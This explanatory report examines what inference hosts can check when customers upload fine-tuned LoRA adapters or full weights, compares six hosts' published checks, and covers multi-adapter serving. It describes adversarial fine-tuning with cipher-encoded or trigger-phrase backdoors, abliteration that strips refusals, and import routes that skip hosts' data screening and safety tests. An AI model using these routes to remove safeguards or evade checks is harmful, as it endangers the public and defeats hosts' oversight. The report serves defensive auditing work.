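# Customer-uploaded adapters and model weights: what a host can check without the training data

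## What does a host see when a customer uploads weights?

A large language model is a neural network that turns a prompt into a reply. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has the weights file can copy, run or change the model. Some developers publish their weights. A company can take one of these published models, called the base model, and train it further on its own examples, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can give the model a firm's tone or a trade's vocabulary, and it can also change which requests the model declines. Developers train chat models to decline requests for things like bomb-making instructions or malware. This learned behaviour, called refusal, is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so further training can weaken it.

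Large models need expensive hardware, which many companies rent. An inference platform, or host, runs models on its own machines and answers requests over the network for a fee. Some hosts also fine-tune models for customers. The customer then sends its training examples to the host, which can check them for harmful content (data screening). Some hosts accept weights that the customer trained elsewhere. The host then never receives the training examples, so it has to judge the model by other means.

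### One customization, two routes

Suppose an insurer has 12,000 old claims letters with good replies and wants a model that drafts such replies. In a hosted training job, it uploads the letters, picks a base model and starts the run. Fireworks AI, a company that serves and fine-tunes open models, documents a job of this size. Its sample code uploads a dataset of 12,000 examples, has the platform validate it, and sets the base model, context length and learning rate. Microsoft (2026) published a sample Azure request for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model produces answers and a grader scores them. The request includes the grader, so the host learns what the customer wants to reward as well as what it wants to imitate.

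The host also sees the model change during training. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI saves a full copy of the model (a checkpoint) after each pass through the data and keeps the last three. When the run ends, the finished model is already on the host's machines, so the host can test it before the customer sends a prompt.

In a weight import, the insurer trains on its own hardware and uploads the result. For a complete model, Fireworks AI asks for a configuration file, the weights and the files of the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model reads. For an adapter, which is a small set of changes to a base model, a settings file and a weights file are enough, and neither contains the insurer's letters. Thinking Machines shows such an export in the documentation for Tinker, its service for training customers' models. The settings file is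 negligible in size, and the weights file is 145.89 MB. The settings are the base model's name, the adapter's rank and scale, and the parts of the network it changes.

| | Hosted training job | Weight import |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Yes, at least while the job runs | No |
| Learning rate, number of passes, grader | Yes | No |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Yes | No |
| Finished weights | Yes | Yes |
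| Identity of the base model | Known, because the host supplies it | Declared by the uploader, or missing |
| Account, prompts and responses | Yes | Yes |

The left-hand column slightly overstates a host's access to training data, because a host can process data without keeping it, and customers with confidential records often want that. Fireworks AI lets customers leave a dataset in the customer's own storage and offers another training option with no stored dataset file. By default, it also deletes checkpoints after about 30 days and retains no inference data. A host on such terms may be able to screen examples as they pass through, but it cannot go back to them if a model later misbehaves. In the last row, both routes have the same limit.

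### What is in an adapter

The adapters in question are mostly LoRA adapters. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method, low-rank adaptation, at Microsoft. Much of a language model consists of matrices, and each one multiplies an incoming list of numbers x to give an outgoing list h. Write W₀ for one such matrix in the base model. Full fine-tuning may alter every entry of it. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and trains an addition:

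h = W₀x + ΔWx, with ΔW = (α/r)BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The customer sets the rank r far below d and k, and the constant α scales the change ΔW. B starts at zero, so ΔW does too, and the customized model begins as an exact copy of the base model. Training then updates only A and B.

An adapter has far fewer entries than the matrix it modifies. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of adapter entries for one matrix as the rank times the sum of the matrix's input and output dimensions. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B has 4096 × 16 = 65,536 entries and A has the same number, for a total of 131,072, or 1/128 of the full matrix. At rank 64, the highest that Fireworks AI accepts, the share is 1/32. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues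 cut the file for one customization from 350 GB to 35 MB by using rank 4 and adapting only two of the matrices in each layer's attention mechanism. A hundred customized models then need about 354 GB of storage, including the base model, instead of 35 TB, which is a large part of why hosts like adapters.

The format also makes an upload easier to inspect. The host can multiply B by A and apply the scale from the settings file to get ΔW, which is exactly the change that the customer's training made to a given weight matrix, without needing a second model for comparison. Hugging Face, which maintains the most familiar library for such files, notes that tools share no agreed adapter format, so the host must match each stored array to the right matrix. The host should inspect the product rather than the two factors, because doubling B and halving A changes every number in the weights file but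 leaves the model unchanged.

An adapter's update, ΔW, is meaningful only as a change to particular base weights, W₀. Hugging Face's library finds the base model by reading a name that the uploader wrote in the adapter's settings file. A host that attaches the adapter to its own copy of the base model knows what W₀ is, regardless of what the uploader claims.

### Why a full checkpoint is harder

A customer can merge an adapter into the base model. Hu and colleagues point out that one can compute W₀ + BA once, store the sum and run it like any other model, with no loss of speed. The resulting file is as big as the base model and doesn't show which part of each weight came from the customer. The same is true after full fine-tuning.

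To recover the customer's change, the host has to subtract the base weights from the customized weights, matrix by matrix. This requires a trusted reference, which is a copy of the base model whose identity the host has established without relying on the uploader, for instance by downloading it from the original publisher. If the customer merged a rank-16 adapter, the subtraction returns that adapter's ΔW, apart from rounding errors. If the customer fine-tuned all the weights, the difference may spread across the whole matrix, but it still contains only the customer's change.

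Subtracting the wrong reference can make the difference misleadingly large or small. If a host subtracts last year's release of a model from a customization of this year's, the difference includes all of the developer's own retraining, which may hide the customer's changes. If the host subtracts a "base model" that the uploader supplied, any alteration present in both copies cancels out. Sometimes no reference is available, because the customer trained a model from scratch or started from one that was never published. A host can still serve such a model. Fireworks AI asks for the address of a corresponding Hugging Face model when a customer wants to fine-tune an uploaded model further, but a customer who only wants to run the upload can leave the address out.

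*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the host's problem. The auditor has the base model's weights and an adapter Δ, but no training data or outputs. It must predict y(Δ), which is 1 if the adapter's maker trained it directly on a given category of harmful content and 0 if not. The paper rules out outputs because it studies image models specialized for child sexual abuse material, which an auditor may not lawfully generate in several jurisdictions, including the United States. Hosts of text models can usually run the upload and read its output, but they also lack the training data.

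### Reading the measurements

Once the host has ΔW, it usually summarizes the matrix by its singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches its input along independent directions, ordered from largest to smallest. A two-by-two matrix with singular values 3 and 0.1 has nearly all its effect along one direction. A 4096-by-4096 ΔW has 4096 singular values, but at most 16 of them are nonzero if it comes from a rank-16 adapter. The host can use these values to measure how big a change is and how concentrated, but it can't determine what the change is for from them alone.

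A detector turns measurements like these, or test results, into a score for each upload. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad item a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. It describes the whole ranking, so it does not depend on the host's pass/fail threshold.

The false positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that the detector flags, does depend on that line. At a busy host, even a low rate means a lot of work. Suppose 10,000 uploads arrive and 50 of them are harmful. A detector that catches 56% of the harmful ones at a false positive rate of 1% flags 28 of the 50, along with about 100 harmless ones. The host then has to review all of the about 128 flagged uploads or turn away about 100 honest customers.

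### How good is data screening?

When a customer uploads weights, the host doesn't see the training examples, though screening them would not be a reliable safeguard. Stanford HAI (2024), in a policy brief on customized models, described an experiment in which ten harmful examples and $0.20 in fees to OpenAI were enough to override many of a model's safeguards. A content filter has a fair chance of catching such examples. But the researchers also wrote examples that contained nothing explicitly harmful and only made the model more willing to follow instructions. Moderation tools did not flag these, and 10 to 100 of them were enough to override the safeguards.

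*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested an auditor built from a language model (Claude Sonnet 4) that could read the training data, query the model before and after fine-tuning, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful prompts. The auditor examined eight malicious fine-tunes and five harmless ones, 20 times each for every combination of tools. All eight attacks used training examples that look innocent individually. In some, the harmful examples were written in a cipher; in another, the data consisted only of number sequences generated by a misaligned model. Ordinary content moderation of the datasets was ineffective against these attacks.

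| What the auditor could use | AUROC | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models | 0.563 | 1.4% |
| Standard benchmark | 0.761 | 19.4% |
| Training data | 0.849 | 23.1% |
| Training data, questions, standard benchmark | 0.849 | 35.6% |
| All tools | 0.811 | 56.2% |

The training data was the best single source of evidence. A host that receives an import could use only the methods in the first two rows, and its questions would do hardly better than guessing. The table also shows why AUROC alone is not enough to compare methods. Reading the data gives an AUROC of 0.849 with or without the other two tools, but adding them makes the detection rate at 1% false positives one and a half times as high. The combination with the highest detection rate also has a lower AUROC than the data by itself.

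The training data helped the auditor largely by showing it how to test the model. Several of the malicious models gave harmful answers only to prompts that used a certain trigger phrase or cipher, which an auditor could work out from the training examples. Egler and colleagues let the auditor rewrite the benchmark prompts to match. Using the data, its questions to the model and the rewritten benchmark together, it caught 45.3% of the malicious audits with no false alarms. The standard benchmark alone caught 0.6%, also with no false alarms. A host that imports a model without its training examples therefore lacks the best clue to how to test it.

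I would not rely on the exact percentages. The five harmless models were audited 100 times in total, so a false positive rate of 1% is one false alarm. The attacks were ones that already get past filters, so the figures don't measure how many clumsier attempts a filter stops. The auditor also had no access to the weights, which Egler and colleagues say would likely help.

### Who gets hurt

How much a host loses with the data depends on what the uploader is up to.

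Some customers knowingly set up a model to produce harmful output for their own use. On the hosted route, screening the training data would stop those who submit openly harmful examples but would probably miss those who disguise them. On the import route, such a customer may have no training examples. They can download a safety-stripped model, one from which someone else has already removed the refusals, and upload that. Some of these models never went through harmful training, because abliteration removes refusals by editing the weights directly, so even perfect screening of their training data would reveal little.

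The insurer means no harm, but the public uses its model, so its own customers are at risk. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals as a side effect. One benign model that Egler and colleagues trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very helpful or coherent. Data screening would rightly have passed the Kashmiri text, and it would have passed the insurer's claims letters too. Testing the finished model protects the public here, and a host can test an imported model as easily as one it trained itself. Screening might have helped with a careless business whose data was poor. Egler and colleagues cite work in which training on insecure code or bad advice made a model misbehave well outside those subjects.

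Some customers publish the models they upload. Uploads to Fireworks AI are private by default, but the owner can list a model in the public catalogue, and anyone with an account can then deploy it. If the model contains a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input, the victims are other customers who deployed it in good faith and never saw the training data either. A content filter might well have missed the backdoor in that data, but a more careful reader might have found it. In one of the audits, the auditor picked out the exact trigger string and described what it did. I think the missing data matters most here, because a tester who does not know the trigger has to guess it.

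Published adapters can also harm people who never use them. Suriyakumar and colleagues report that offenders fine-tune image models to depict particular children and share the adapters, which are small and easy to exchange. Screening the training data could have helped here, at least for known images. The same researchers screened their own training sets with hashing and classification software from Thorn, a child-protection organization, to remove any such material. A host that receives only the weights has no images to screen. There are also too many adapters to review by hand. CivitAI, a site for sharing image models, reports that hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs were trained in a single month.

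### When an import is a bypass

All this assumes a host that would have screened the data if it had received it. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, documentation from the GPT-4o period, describes a host that checks training data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm before a job starts, and tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it. If such a host also accepted outside weights and ran neither check on them, a customer whose dataset had failed could bypass the screening by training elsewhere and uploading the result. A host that only serves models, or that fine-tunes them without inspecting the data, has no screening to bypass. It may still be serving dangerous models, but accepting uploads has not weakened its checks.

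Customers who fine-tune OpenAI's models through its fine-tuning service can use the results only through OpenAI. They never receive the weights, so they can't upload them to another host. OpenAI tests each newly fine-tuned model in 13 categories of harm and blocks those that fail too often. The service is closing. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retirements, organizations that had never fine-tuned lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base models they are built on. Customers who want a new custom model after that January will presumably turn to other hosts, and often to published base models, whose weights they can train anywhere.

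## Do hosts check imported weights as they check their own training jobs?

Hosts' public instructions describe much lighter checks on imported weights than OpenAI and Microsoft apply to fine-tuning jobs on closed models. The import instructions from six hosts (Fireworks AI, Together AI, Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry, Cloudflare Workers AI and Weights & Biases) all set rules about which uploads will run, but none describes a test of how an uploaded model answers harmful requests. This is only weak evidence that the hosts run no such test, since they may keep one private to avoid helping people evade it.

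### Checks on a hosted training job

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure OpenAI, where it checks both the training data and the finished model. If Microsoft finds harmful content above a set severity in the data, the job fails. The customer receives a list of the harm categories involved and pays nothing.

The check on training data is separate from the filters on a deployed model's prompts and replies. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Ayala (2025) reported that her organization had permission to change the filters on its deployed models, but its fine-tuning job still failed because Microsoft's check found violence in the data, with a count of 70. The organization needed those examples because it was building a classifier, which must learn from violent text to recognize it. A customer like this has an honest reason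 to train elsewhere and import the result.

OpenAI also checks both the data and the finished model. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that OpenAI had rejected jobs on GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini because of an "unsafe training file", although the customer considered the data clean. Another poster complained that OpenAI could block a dataset a month after its owner had tuned everything around it.

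In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer had trained GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into analysis plans, but the finished model failed OpenAI's safety evaluation. The customer then repeated an older run that had passed, using the same data, random seed and settings, and this time it failed too, so the evaluation had presumably changed between the two runs. According to a reply, OpenAI had released an update to prevent a recurrence.

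The people making these complaints believe OpenAI stopped them wrongly, so the complaints can't show how often the checks are right. They do show that either check could stop a customer. OpenAI's forum also lists a thread, active in March 2026, about a job that failed with an internal error during an evaluation of refusals, so OpenAI was apparently still testing finished models then.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. In July 2026 it stopped taking new jobs from organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and it will stop taking all new jobs on January 6, 2027. Fine-tuned models shut down together with their base models, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both leave the standard API on January 14, 2027. Microsoft still offered fine-tuning through Azure OpenAI in April 2026.

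### What hosts check in an uploaded file

Like Fireworks AI, Together AI both serves and fine-tunes open models. It gives the most explicit account of how it validates uploads. It automatically checks that an uploaded adapter's weights are in the safetensors format and that the adapter is compatible with its base model. The format rule is partly for security, because some older formats can carry code that runs when the file is loaded. If an upload fails, Together AI reports which rule it broke, how serious the problem is and what went wrong. Both the insurer's adapter and one trained to write convincing phishing emails would pass these checks.

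Together AI does not explain how it judges compatibility. Comparing matrix sizes would rule out most mismatches. But two releases of one model family can have the same matrix sizes, so a match would not prove which release the customer trained on.

Fireworks AI also validates uploads before customers can deploy them. An adapter may change only certain parts of the network, and the rank in its settings file must be a whole number from 4 to 64. Fireworks AI ignores any additional fields in that file. For a complete model, the listed requirements are a supported architecture and the right set of files.

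Fireworks AI runs one kind of uploaded model on a test input. When a model that accepts images starts up, the platform automatically passes a sample image through it. If the image-processing files are missing or inconsistent, the deployment fails, even if the weights have loaded and the model can generate text. This check is meant to find broken uploads, but Fireworks AI could also test the model with a set of harmful requests at the same point.

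A customer who uploads a complete model to Fireworks AI can also supply a custom chat template, which formats a conversation's instructions and messages into the text the model reads. An adapter uses the base model's template instead. A custom template can add instructions, so a host that tests the weights with a standard template may not see how the model will behave for users.

Cloudflare, a network company, runs models for developers through its Workers AI service. According to its *Using LoRA adapters*, an adapter file must be smaller than 300 MB and the adapter's rank can be at most 32. The customer must use two exact file names and write one of three model families into the settings file. An account can hold up to 100 adapters. For customers who haven't trained their own, Cloudflare links to a collection of compatible adapters on Hugging Face and says that most others within its limits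 should work. A customer who downloads one of these may know as little about the training data as Cloudflare does, so asking the uploader to describe the data would not always help.

Weights & Biases (W&B) sells tools for tracking machine-learning experiments and also runs models. It requires a standard adapter format and a particular storage region, and customers must name the base model so that W&B can load the adapter with the right weights. Customers can upload an adapter trained elsewhere or train one through W&B, and they call either kind by giving its address in the request. They update a model by swapping in a new adapter file, so W&B would have to run a safety test on every version. Otherwise, a customer could pass with a harmless adapter and replace it the next day. Cloudflare doesn't let customers edit an adapter's files after upload, so a test result there would continue to apply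 to those files.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers import models into Amazon Bedrock, its service for running models. The requirements in its guide, *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model*, are mostly about what its systems can run. The model must have a supported architecture, such as Llama, Mistral or Qwen, which the import job detects automatically, and a context length below 128,000 tokens. The weights must be in the safetensors format and take up less than 200 GB for a text model, or 100 GB for one that also handles images. AWS also accepts models that a customer has trained from scratch, which have no base model whose weights could be subtracted from the uploaded ones. When AWS announced the feature in April 2024, it mentioned "an automated validation process" but didn't explain what the process covers. It may well only check the technical requirements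 in the guide.

Microsoft Foundry is Microsoft's platform for building and running AI applications. Since March 2026, customers have been able to import their own weights, which Fireworks AI then runs. In the April 2026 instructions, Microsoft asks the customer to choose the matching architecture from a list, upload the weights and wait until Foundry shows the model as registered. The import fails if files are missing. At that time, Microsoft accepted only complete models, not adapters. After deployment, Microsoft recommends that the customer send a test prompt and check that the model returns a valid response.

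### Tests of how the model behaves

For a time, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described a behavioural test for models that customers fine-tuned inside Bedrock, as its successive versions show.

In August 2024, AWS wrote that it might run classifiers, which sort text by type of harm, on the use of Amazon's Titan models and other companies' models. It did not mention fine-tuning. By June 2026, AWS had added that the classifiers might also run on models that customers had fine-tuned in Bedrock, and that a customer might have to pay for a fine-tuning job that failed because automated tests found the model's responses inconsistent with the model provider's licence terms and policies. The second addition implies that AWS tests fine-tuned models' responses against the provider's rules, so the standard may have differed between base models. AWS did not mention imported models in either addition.

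In November 2026, the version on the site of the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, a separate AWS cloud for European customers, no longer mentioned failed fine-tuning jobs, or fine-tuned models at all, and it still didn't mention imported ones. AWS may have dropped the tests, or only the sentence about who pays for them. The difference could also be regional, since AWS warns that its services may vary by region. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, records that AWS revised its terms on Bedrock's abuse detection and content retention on June 2, 2026. AWS was evidently rewriting its rules in this area around that time, so a general change is more likely than a European exception.

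In April 2026, AWS described a similar test for models made through Nova Forge, a programme in which customers build their own versions of Amazon's Nova models. Customers can run these models on SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning platform. *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* covers classifiers on prompts and replies, and automated tests of the model's responses. If the responses conflict with AWS's terms and policies, the inference job can fail, and the customer may still have to pay for it.

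AWS attaches these tests to running the model, and testing responses works the same way wherever the model was trained, so AWS could also test an imported Llama model. A likely reason for the difference is that Nova is Amazon's own product, so a harmful version would reflect on Amazon, whereas other companies usually develop the models that customers import.

Microsoft is more open than the other hosts about what it does not check. According to its documentation for the Fireworks service, Microsoft does not evaluate the safety or security of any model that customers deploy through it, and customers alone are responsible for evaluating a model before they put it into production. The disclaimer covers the ready-made models in this part of the catalogue as well as custom imports. Microsoft's *Announcing Fireworks AI on Microsoft Foundry* (davevoutila, 2026) contrasts these models with those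 Azure sells directly, which go through safety and risk assessments under Microsoft's own standard.

Microsoft does offer customers a tool for checking a model themselves. One version of GPT-4o sends adversarial prompts to the customer's application, and a second labels the replies for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content, and for susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). The insurer could use this to find out whether training on claims letters had weakened its model's refusals. Microsoft cautions that the tool works best in English and that a person should review the results. The tool only produces ratings, so a customer who wants a harmful model can skip the evaluation or ignore a bad result. Azure OpenAI's test is stronger in this respect, because Microsoft runs it and a failure prevents deployment.

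Neither Microsoft nor Fireworks AI has publicly committed to testing models imported through Foundry, so it is unclear whether either company does. Fireworks AI runs the models on its own infrastructure within Azure, but its upload guide mentions no safety test. Microsoft handles billing and the customer's account, and leaves testing to the customer.

### Monitoring in use

A host can also monitor a model after deployment. AWS's November 2026 rules are the most detailed, but the strictest of them apply to closed models. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps traffic flagged by its classifiers for up to 30 days. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it generally keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may review what the classifiers flag. In June 2026, AWS still described its abuse detection as fully automated, with no human review and no stored prompts or replies.

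The November retention rule for OpenAI's models exempts gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI publishes as open weights and whose customized versions AWS accepts for import. AWS reserves the right to use automated detection on Bedrock generally, which could include imported models. But under these general rules, it describes storing and reviewing prompts or replies only to determine whether flagged material is child sexual abuse material. AWS describes its closest monitoring for models whose weights customers never receive, even though refusals are easiest to remove from a model whose weights anyone can edit.

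Imported models on Bedrock can also use Guardrails, AWS's filters for prompts and replies. AWS's product page *Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import* lists Guardrails among the features customers can add, alongside tools for searching documents and building agents. The filters could protect the insurer's customers from bad replies, but someone who deliberately imports a safety-stripped model can leave them off.

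When a customer deploys a ready-made Fireworks model from the Foundry catalogue, Microsoft applies a default content filter unless the customer selects a different one. The instructions for deploying an imported model don't include a filter step, only entering a name, choosing the amount of computing capacity and accepting the pricing terms. Foundry may still apply the default filter, but Microsoft doesn't promise this. Microsoft also warns that content filtering is unavailable for certain types of other models in its catalogue, so one can't assume that every deployment has it.

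Together AI reserves the right to monitor use for compliance with its terms of service, which it updated in May 2026. But if a customer turns on zero data retention, Together AI stores prompts and outputs only as long as it needs to process a request. It may still collect technical data, such as logs and usage statistics, and use them to look for abuse, but these records exclude the content of conversations. They could show that an account had sent 50,000 requests overnight to a newly uploaded adapter, but not whether the requests were about car insurance or stolen passwords. Together AI could classify the text while processing it, but its terms don't commit it to doing so. Fireworks AI retains no inference data by default, so it would also have difficulty reviewing old conversations.

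### What customers promise

Hosts also rely on contracts. Under Together AI's terms, customers are responsible for what they put into the service and what comes out. They may not use it to communicate obscene or unlawful material, anything harmful to minors, or anything that encourages crime. The definition of customer content lists text, images and prompts, but not weights. This probably matters little, because customers are responsible for output from any model. Together AI can suspend an account to prevent a credible risk of harm, so it doesn't need to prove a breach first.

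ConductAtlas quotes a Fireworks AI clause that permits use only in compliance with the company's terms and applicable law. Its entry *Acceptable Use Policy* records another clause, on prohibited content.

AWS's rule against circumventing safety filters doesn't clearly cover models whose safeguards were removed before import. According to ConductAtlas, AWS's service terms forbid customers to use Bedrock to disable or circumvent safety filters in Bedrock or in the models available there. Someone who removes a model's refusals on their own computer has not used Bedrock to do it. AWS could argue that running the altered model on Bedrock circumvents the safeguards of the original, which may also be available there. The customer could answer that the import is a different model and that its safeguards were already gone.

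AWS can rely more on its rules about what customers do with a model. The AWS Responsible AI Policy forbids intentional deception, unlawful tracking and sexual imagery of people who have not consented. It applies to the use of AWS's AI services in general, so it covers imported models as well as those from the catalogue. The import guide also tells customers to make sure they comply with the licence of the model they bring, and AWS requires customers to follow its technical documentation. A customer who violates the base model's licence may therefore also be violating AWS's terms.

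A contract gives the host grounds to close an account, but the host first has to discover the violation. A host that runs no safety test before deployment and stores no conversations may depend on an outside complaint. If the customer uses the model privately and the victims never learn which company ran it, the host may not receive one.

### The hosts side by side

"Unconfirmed" in the table marks a practice that the host's import instructions neither describe nor exclude.

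| Host | Hosted training jobs | Checks on imported files | Safety test before an import goes live | Monitoring in use | Customer's duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | Validates datasets; screening for harmful content unconfirmed | Required files, architecture; for adapters, rank and parts changed; sample image at start-up for models that accept images | None described | Unconfirmed; retains no inference data by default | Obey the law and the terms, including limits on content |
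| Together AI | Data screening unconfirmed | Safetensors format; compatibility with the base model | None described | May monitor for compliance; customer can turn off storage of prompts and outputs | Take responsibility for inputs and outputs; no unlawful or obscene material |
| Amazon Bedrock | Tests of the fine-tuned model's responses, as of June 2026; data screening unconfirmed | Architecture, size, context length, format | None described | May use automated detection; imports not named | Follow AWS's policies and the model's licence |
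| Microsoft Foundry | Data screening and a test of the finished model for Azure OpenAI | Architecture and required files | None by Microsoft, which leaves testing to the customer | Default filter on catalogue models; unconfirmed for imports | Carry out all safety evaluations |
| Cloudflare Workers AI | None in its adapter guide; customers train elsewhere | File size, names, rank, model family | None described | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
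| W&B | Data screening unconfirmed | Format, base-model name, storage region | None described | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

### Which imports avoid a check?

In its guide, Cloudflare tells customers to train adapters elsewhere, so every adapter is imported. There is no data screening that a customer could avoid by importing one.

For Fireworks AI, Together AI and W&B, the answer depends on whether they screen training data for harmful content when they run the training themselves. Fireworks AI validates datasets, but it may check only that each example has the right format. In that case, a customer with harmful data could train on Fireworks AI about as easily as import weights trained elsewhere. If any of the three hosts does screen the content, a customer can avoid that screening completely by importing weights, because checks on file formats and base models don't detect harmful training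 data. These hosts could settle the question by publishing what their dataset checks cover.

In June 2026, customers who imported a model into Bedrock avoided a documented check. A model that a customer fine-tuned on Bedrock could fail AWS's tests of its responses, but AWS described no such test for models imported through Custom Model Import. This difference concerned tests of the finished model, since AWS's statements on abuse detection did not cover screening of training text. If AWS has since stopped testing models fine-tuned on Bedrock, the difference no longer exists.

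The gap between checks on imported weights and checks on training jobs is clearest at Microsoft. A customer whose dataset fails Azure OpenAI's screening can't use it to fine-tune a GPT model there. But the customer can use it to train gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI publishes, on other hardware and then import the result into Foundry. Microsoft would not see the dataset and, by its own account, would not test the model. The customer has to use a different base model, which may be less capable, but that may hardly matter for a narrow job such as Ayala's classifier.

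The gap is between two services on the same platform, so it doesn't show that Microsoft checks hosted training on open models more strictly than imports of the same models. When the Fireworks service launched, Fireworks AI still listed fine-tuning inside Foundry as a future plan, so there was no hosted training on those models to compare with imports. Microsoft could still test imported models as it already tests finished Azure OpenAI models, because that test requires only a model's answers.

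## What new risks come from serving many customers' adapters on one model?

If a host gave the insurer its own copy of a base model, someone would have to pay for the processors (GPUs) that run it, even when no claims letters come in. Adapters let hundreds of customers share one copy. The host then has to keep those customers separate in software, and a safety test of each upload can't show whether that separation works.

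A harmful adapter endangers the people who use it and anyone they target. Sharing a model also puts the other customers on the same machines at risk. Their answers may be late or wrong, and their prompts may leak, even if every adapter on the machine is harmless.

### One batch, many adapters

Suppose a law firm has an adapter for the same base model as the insurer, and both send a prompt at the same moment. Each request names its adapter. In KServe, an open-source system for deploying models, the adapter's name goes in the field that would otherwise hold the base model's name (*LoRA Adapters for LLMInferenceService*). Usually, the request can then join the current batch if the adapter is in GPU memory or there is room to load it, and otherwise waits in a queue, according to *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026).

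At each matrix that the adapters change, the software multiplies the base weights W₀ by both inputs together. It then computes each customer's own term and adds it to that customer's result:

Insurer: h₁ = W₀x₁ + s₁B₁A₁x₁

Law firm: h₂ = W₀x₂ + s₂B₂A₂x₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the adapters' scales, α/r. Sharing W₀ saves time because, when a model generates text, reading the weights from memory takes longer than calculating with them. A host therefore wants to serve as many requests as it can with each read. The extra terms add little computation, because A reduces each input to r numbers before B expands them again. At rank 16, this adds less than 1% to the multiplications for a 4096 by 4096 matrix.

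The insurer's formula contains none of the law firm's matrices, and the model's attention mechanism uses only text from the same request. So as long as the software attaches the right adapter to each request, the law firm's adapter can't change the insurer's answers, apart from tiny rounding differences. Even if the law firm had uploaded an adapter that removed the model's safety training, the insurer's model would still refuse harmful requests as before.

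Two research systems, Punica and S-LoRA, established this way of serving. According to *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), Punica contributed GPU code that computes the terms of many different adapters at once. S-LoRA contributed a shared pool of GPU memory for adapters of different ranks and for the stored state of ongoing requests. *LoRA Serving*, the guide for the current open-source engine SGLang, credits both systems. vLLM, another open-source engine, also serves many adapters on one model. According to NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, the company's Dynamo software sends each request to a machine that already holds the right adapter.

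Some designs weaken the separation to save time or memory. dLoRA sometimes merges an adapter into the base weights and must remove it before serving anyone else from the same copy. Other designs compress many customers' adapters into one shared set of matrices. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) warns that this may raise data isolation concerns when the shared matrices come from private adapters. Its method builds the shared part from the provider's public data instead.

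### Slow neighbours

Adapters compete for GPU memory with the base model and with ongoing requests. They are typically less than 1% of the base model's size, according to *Multi-LoRA deployment*, the guide to another serving system, Ray, but some are much bigger. At rank 64, Chen and colleagues report that an adapter for Llama 3 8B takes 0.21 GB, so 474 fit in 100 GB. An adapter for Qwen3 30B-A3B takes 6.18 GB, about a tenth of the model's own size, so only 16 fit. Each layer of that model has 128 alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and the adapter carries changes for every one.

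Chen and colleagues served 256 adapters for Mixtral 8x7B, another mixture-of-experts model, and varied how many fit in memory. When few did, the slowest 5% of requests waited up to hundreds of seconds for the first word, against a target of 0.25 seconds. A customer with a large adapter can also slow down customers with small ones. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) attributes part of the slowdown in shared serving to running adapters of different ranks together. Its method of placing adapters by rank and popularity cut the wait for the first word by a factor of up to nine.

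A behavioural test would not catch any of this, because the adapter that causes the delay may give good answers. Limits on size do help. Cloudflare's caps on rank, file size and adapters per account protect the other customers sharing the model.

### Approving an exact revision

A test result holds only until the customer swaps in a new file, as W&B's customers can. Common serving software, including SGLang, NVIDIA's Dynamo and vLLM, can load and unload adapters while the model is running. But vLLM's documentation warns against using this feature in production outside "an isolated, fully trusted environment". An older version of the warning says this is because users may take part in managing the adapters. The warning therefore applies to a host with outside customers, unless the host puts its own checks between the customer and the loading command.

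If a host approves an adapter by name, it doesn't know which weights it has approved. KServe loads all its adapters when the service starts, and its settings list a name and a storage address for each one, but no revision. If the owner replaces the files at that address, the next restart could load untested weights under the approved name.

The host can avoid this by tying its approval to a content hash, a short code computed from the file's bytes. Any change to the bytes produces a different code. The host computes the hash when it tests the adapter and again at every load, and refuses to serve a file that doesn't match. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added such a hash to SGLang for a different purpose. That hash covers the name, number format, shape and contents of every stored array, as well as the settings that affect the result.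 Hashing a 40 MB adapter took 1.06 seconds on a first load and 0.06 seconds on a repeat, which is very little time compared with a safety test.

The approval should also name the exact release of the base model, since a host may update the model without changing its name. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* similarly argues that a service needs to connect an approval to the exact model bytes, configuration and adapter state it runs. Secure hardware could sign a record of what the software loaded, which is a form of attestation.

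A content hash is stricter than it needs to be. If a customer doubles matrix B and halves matrix A, the hash changes but the model doesn't, and the host repeats its tests needlessly. This seems a minor drawback, because the host can keep serving the old revision while it tests the new one. An honest customer who updates every day waits a little longer for each update, without losing service.

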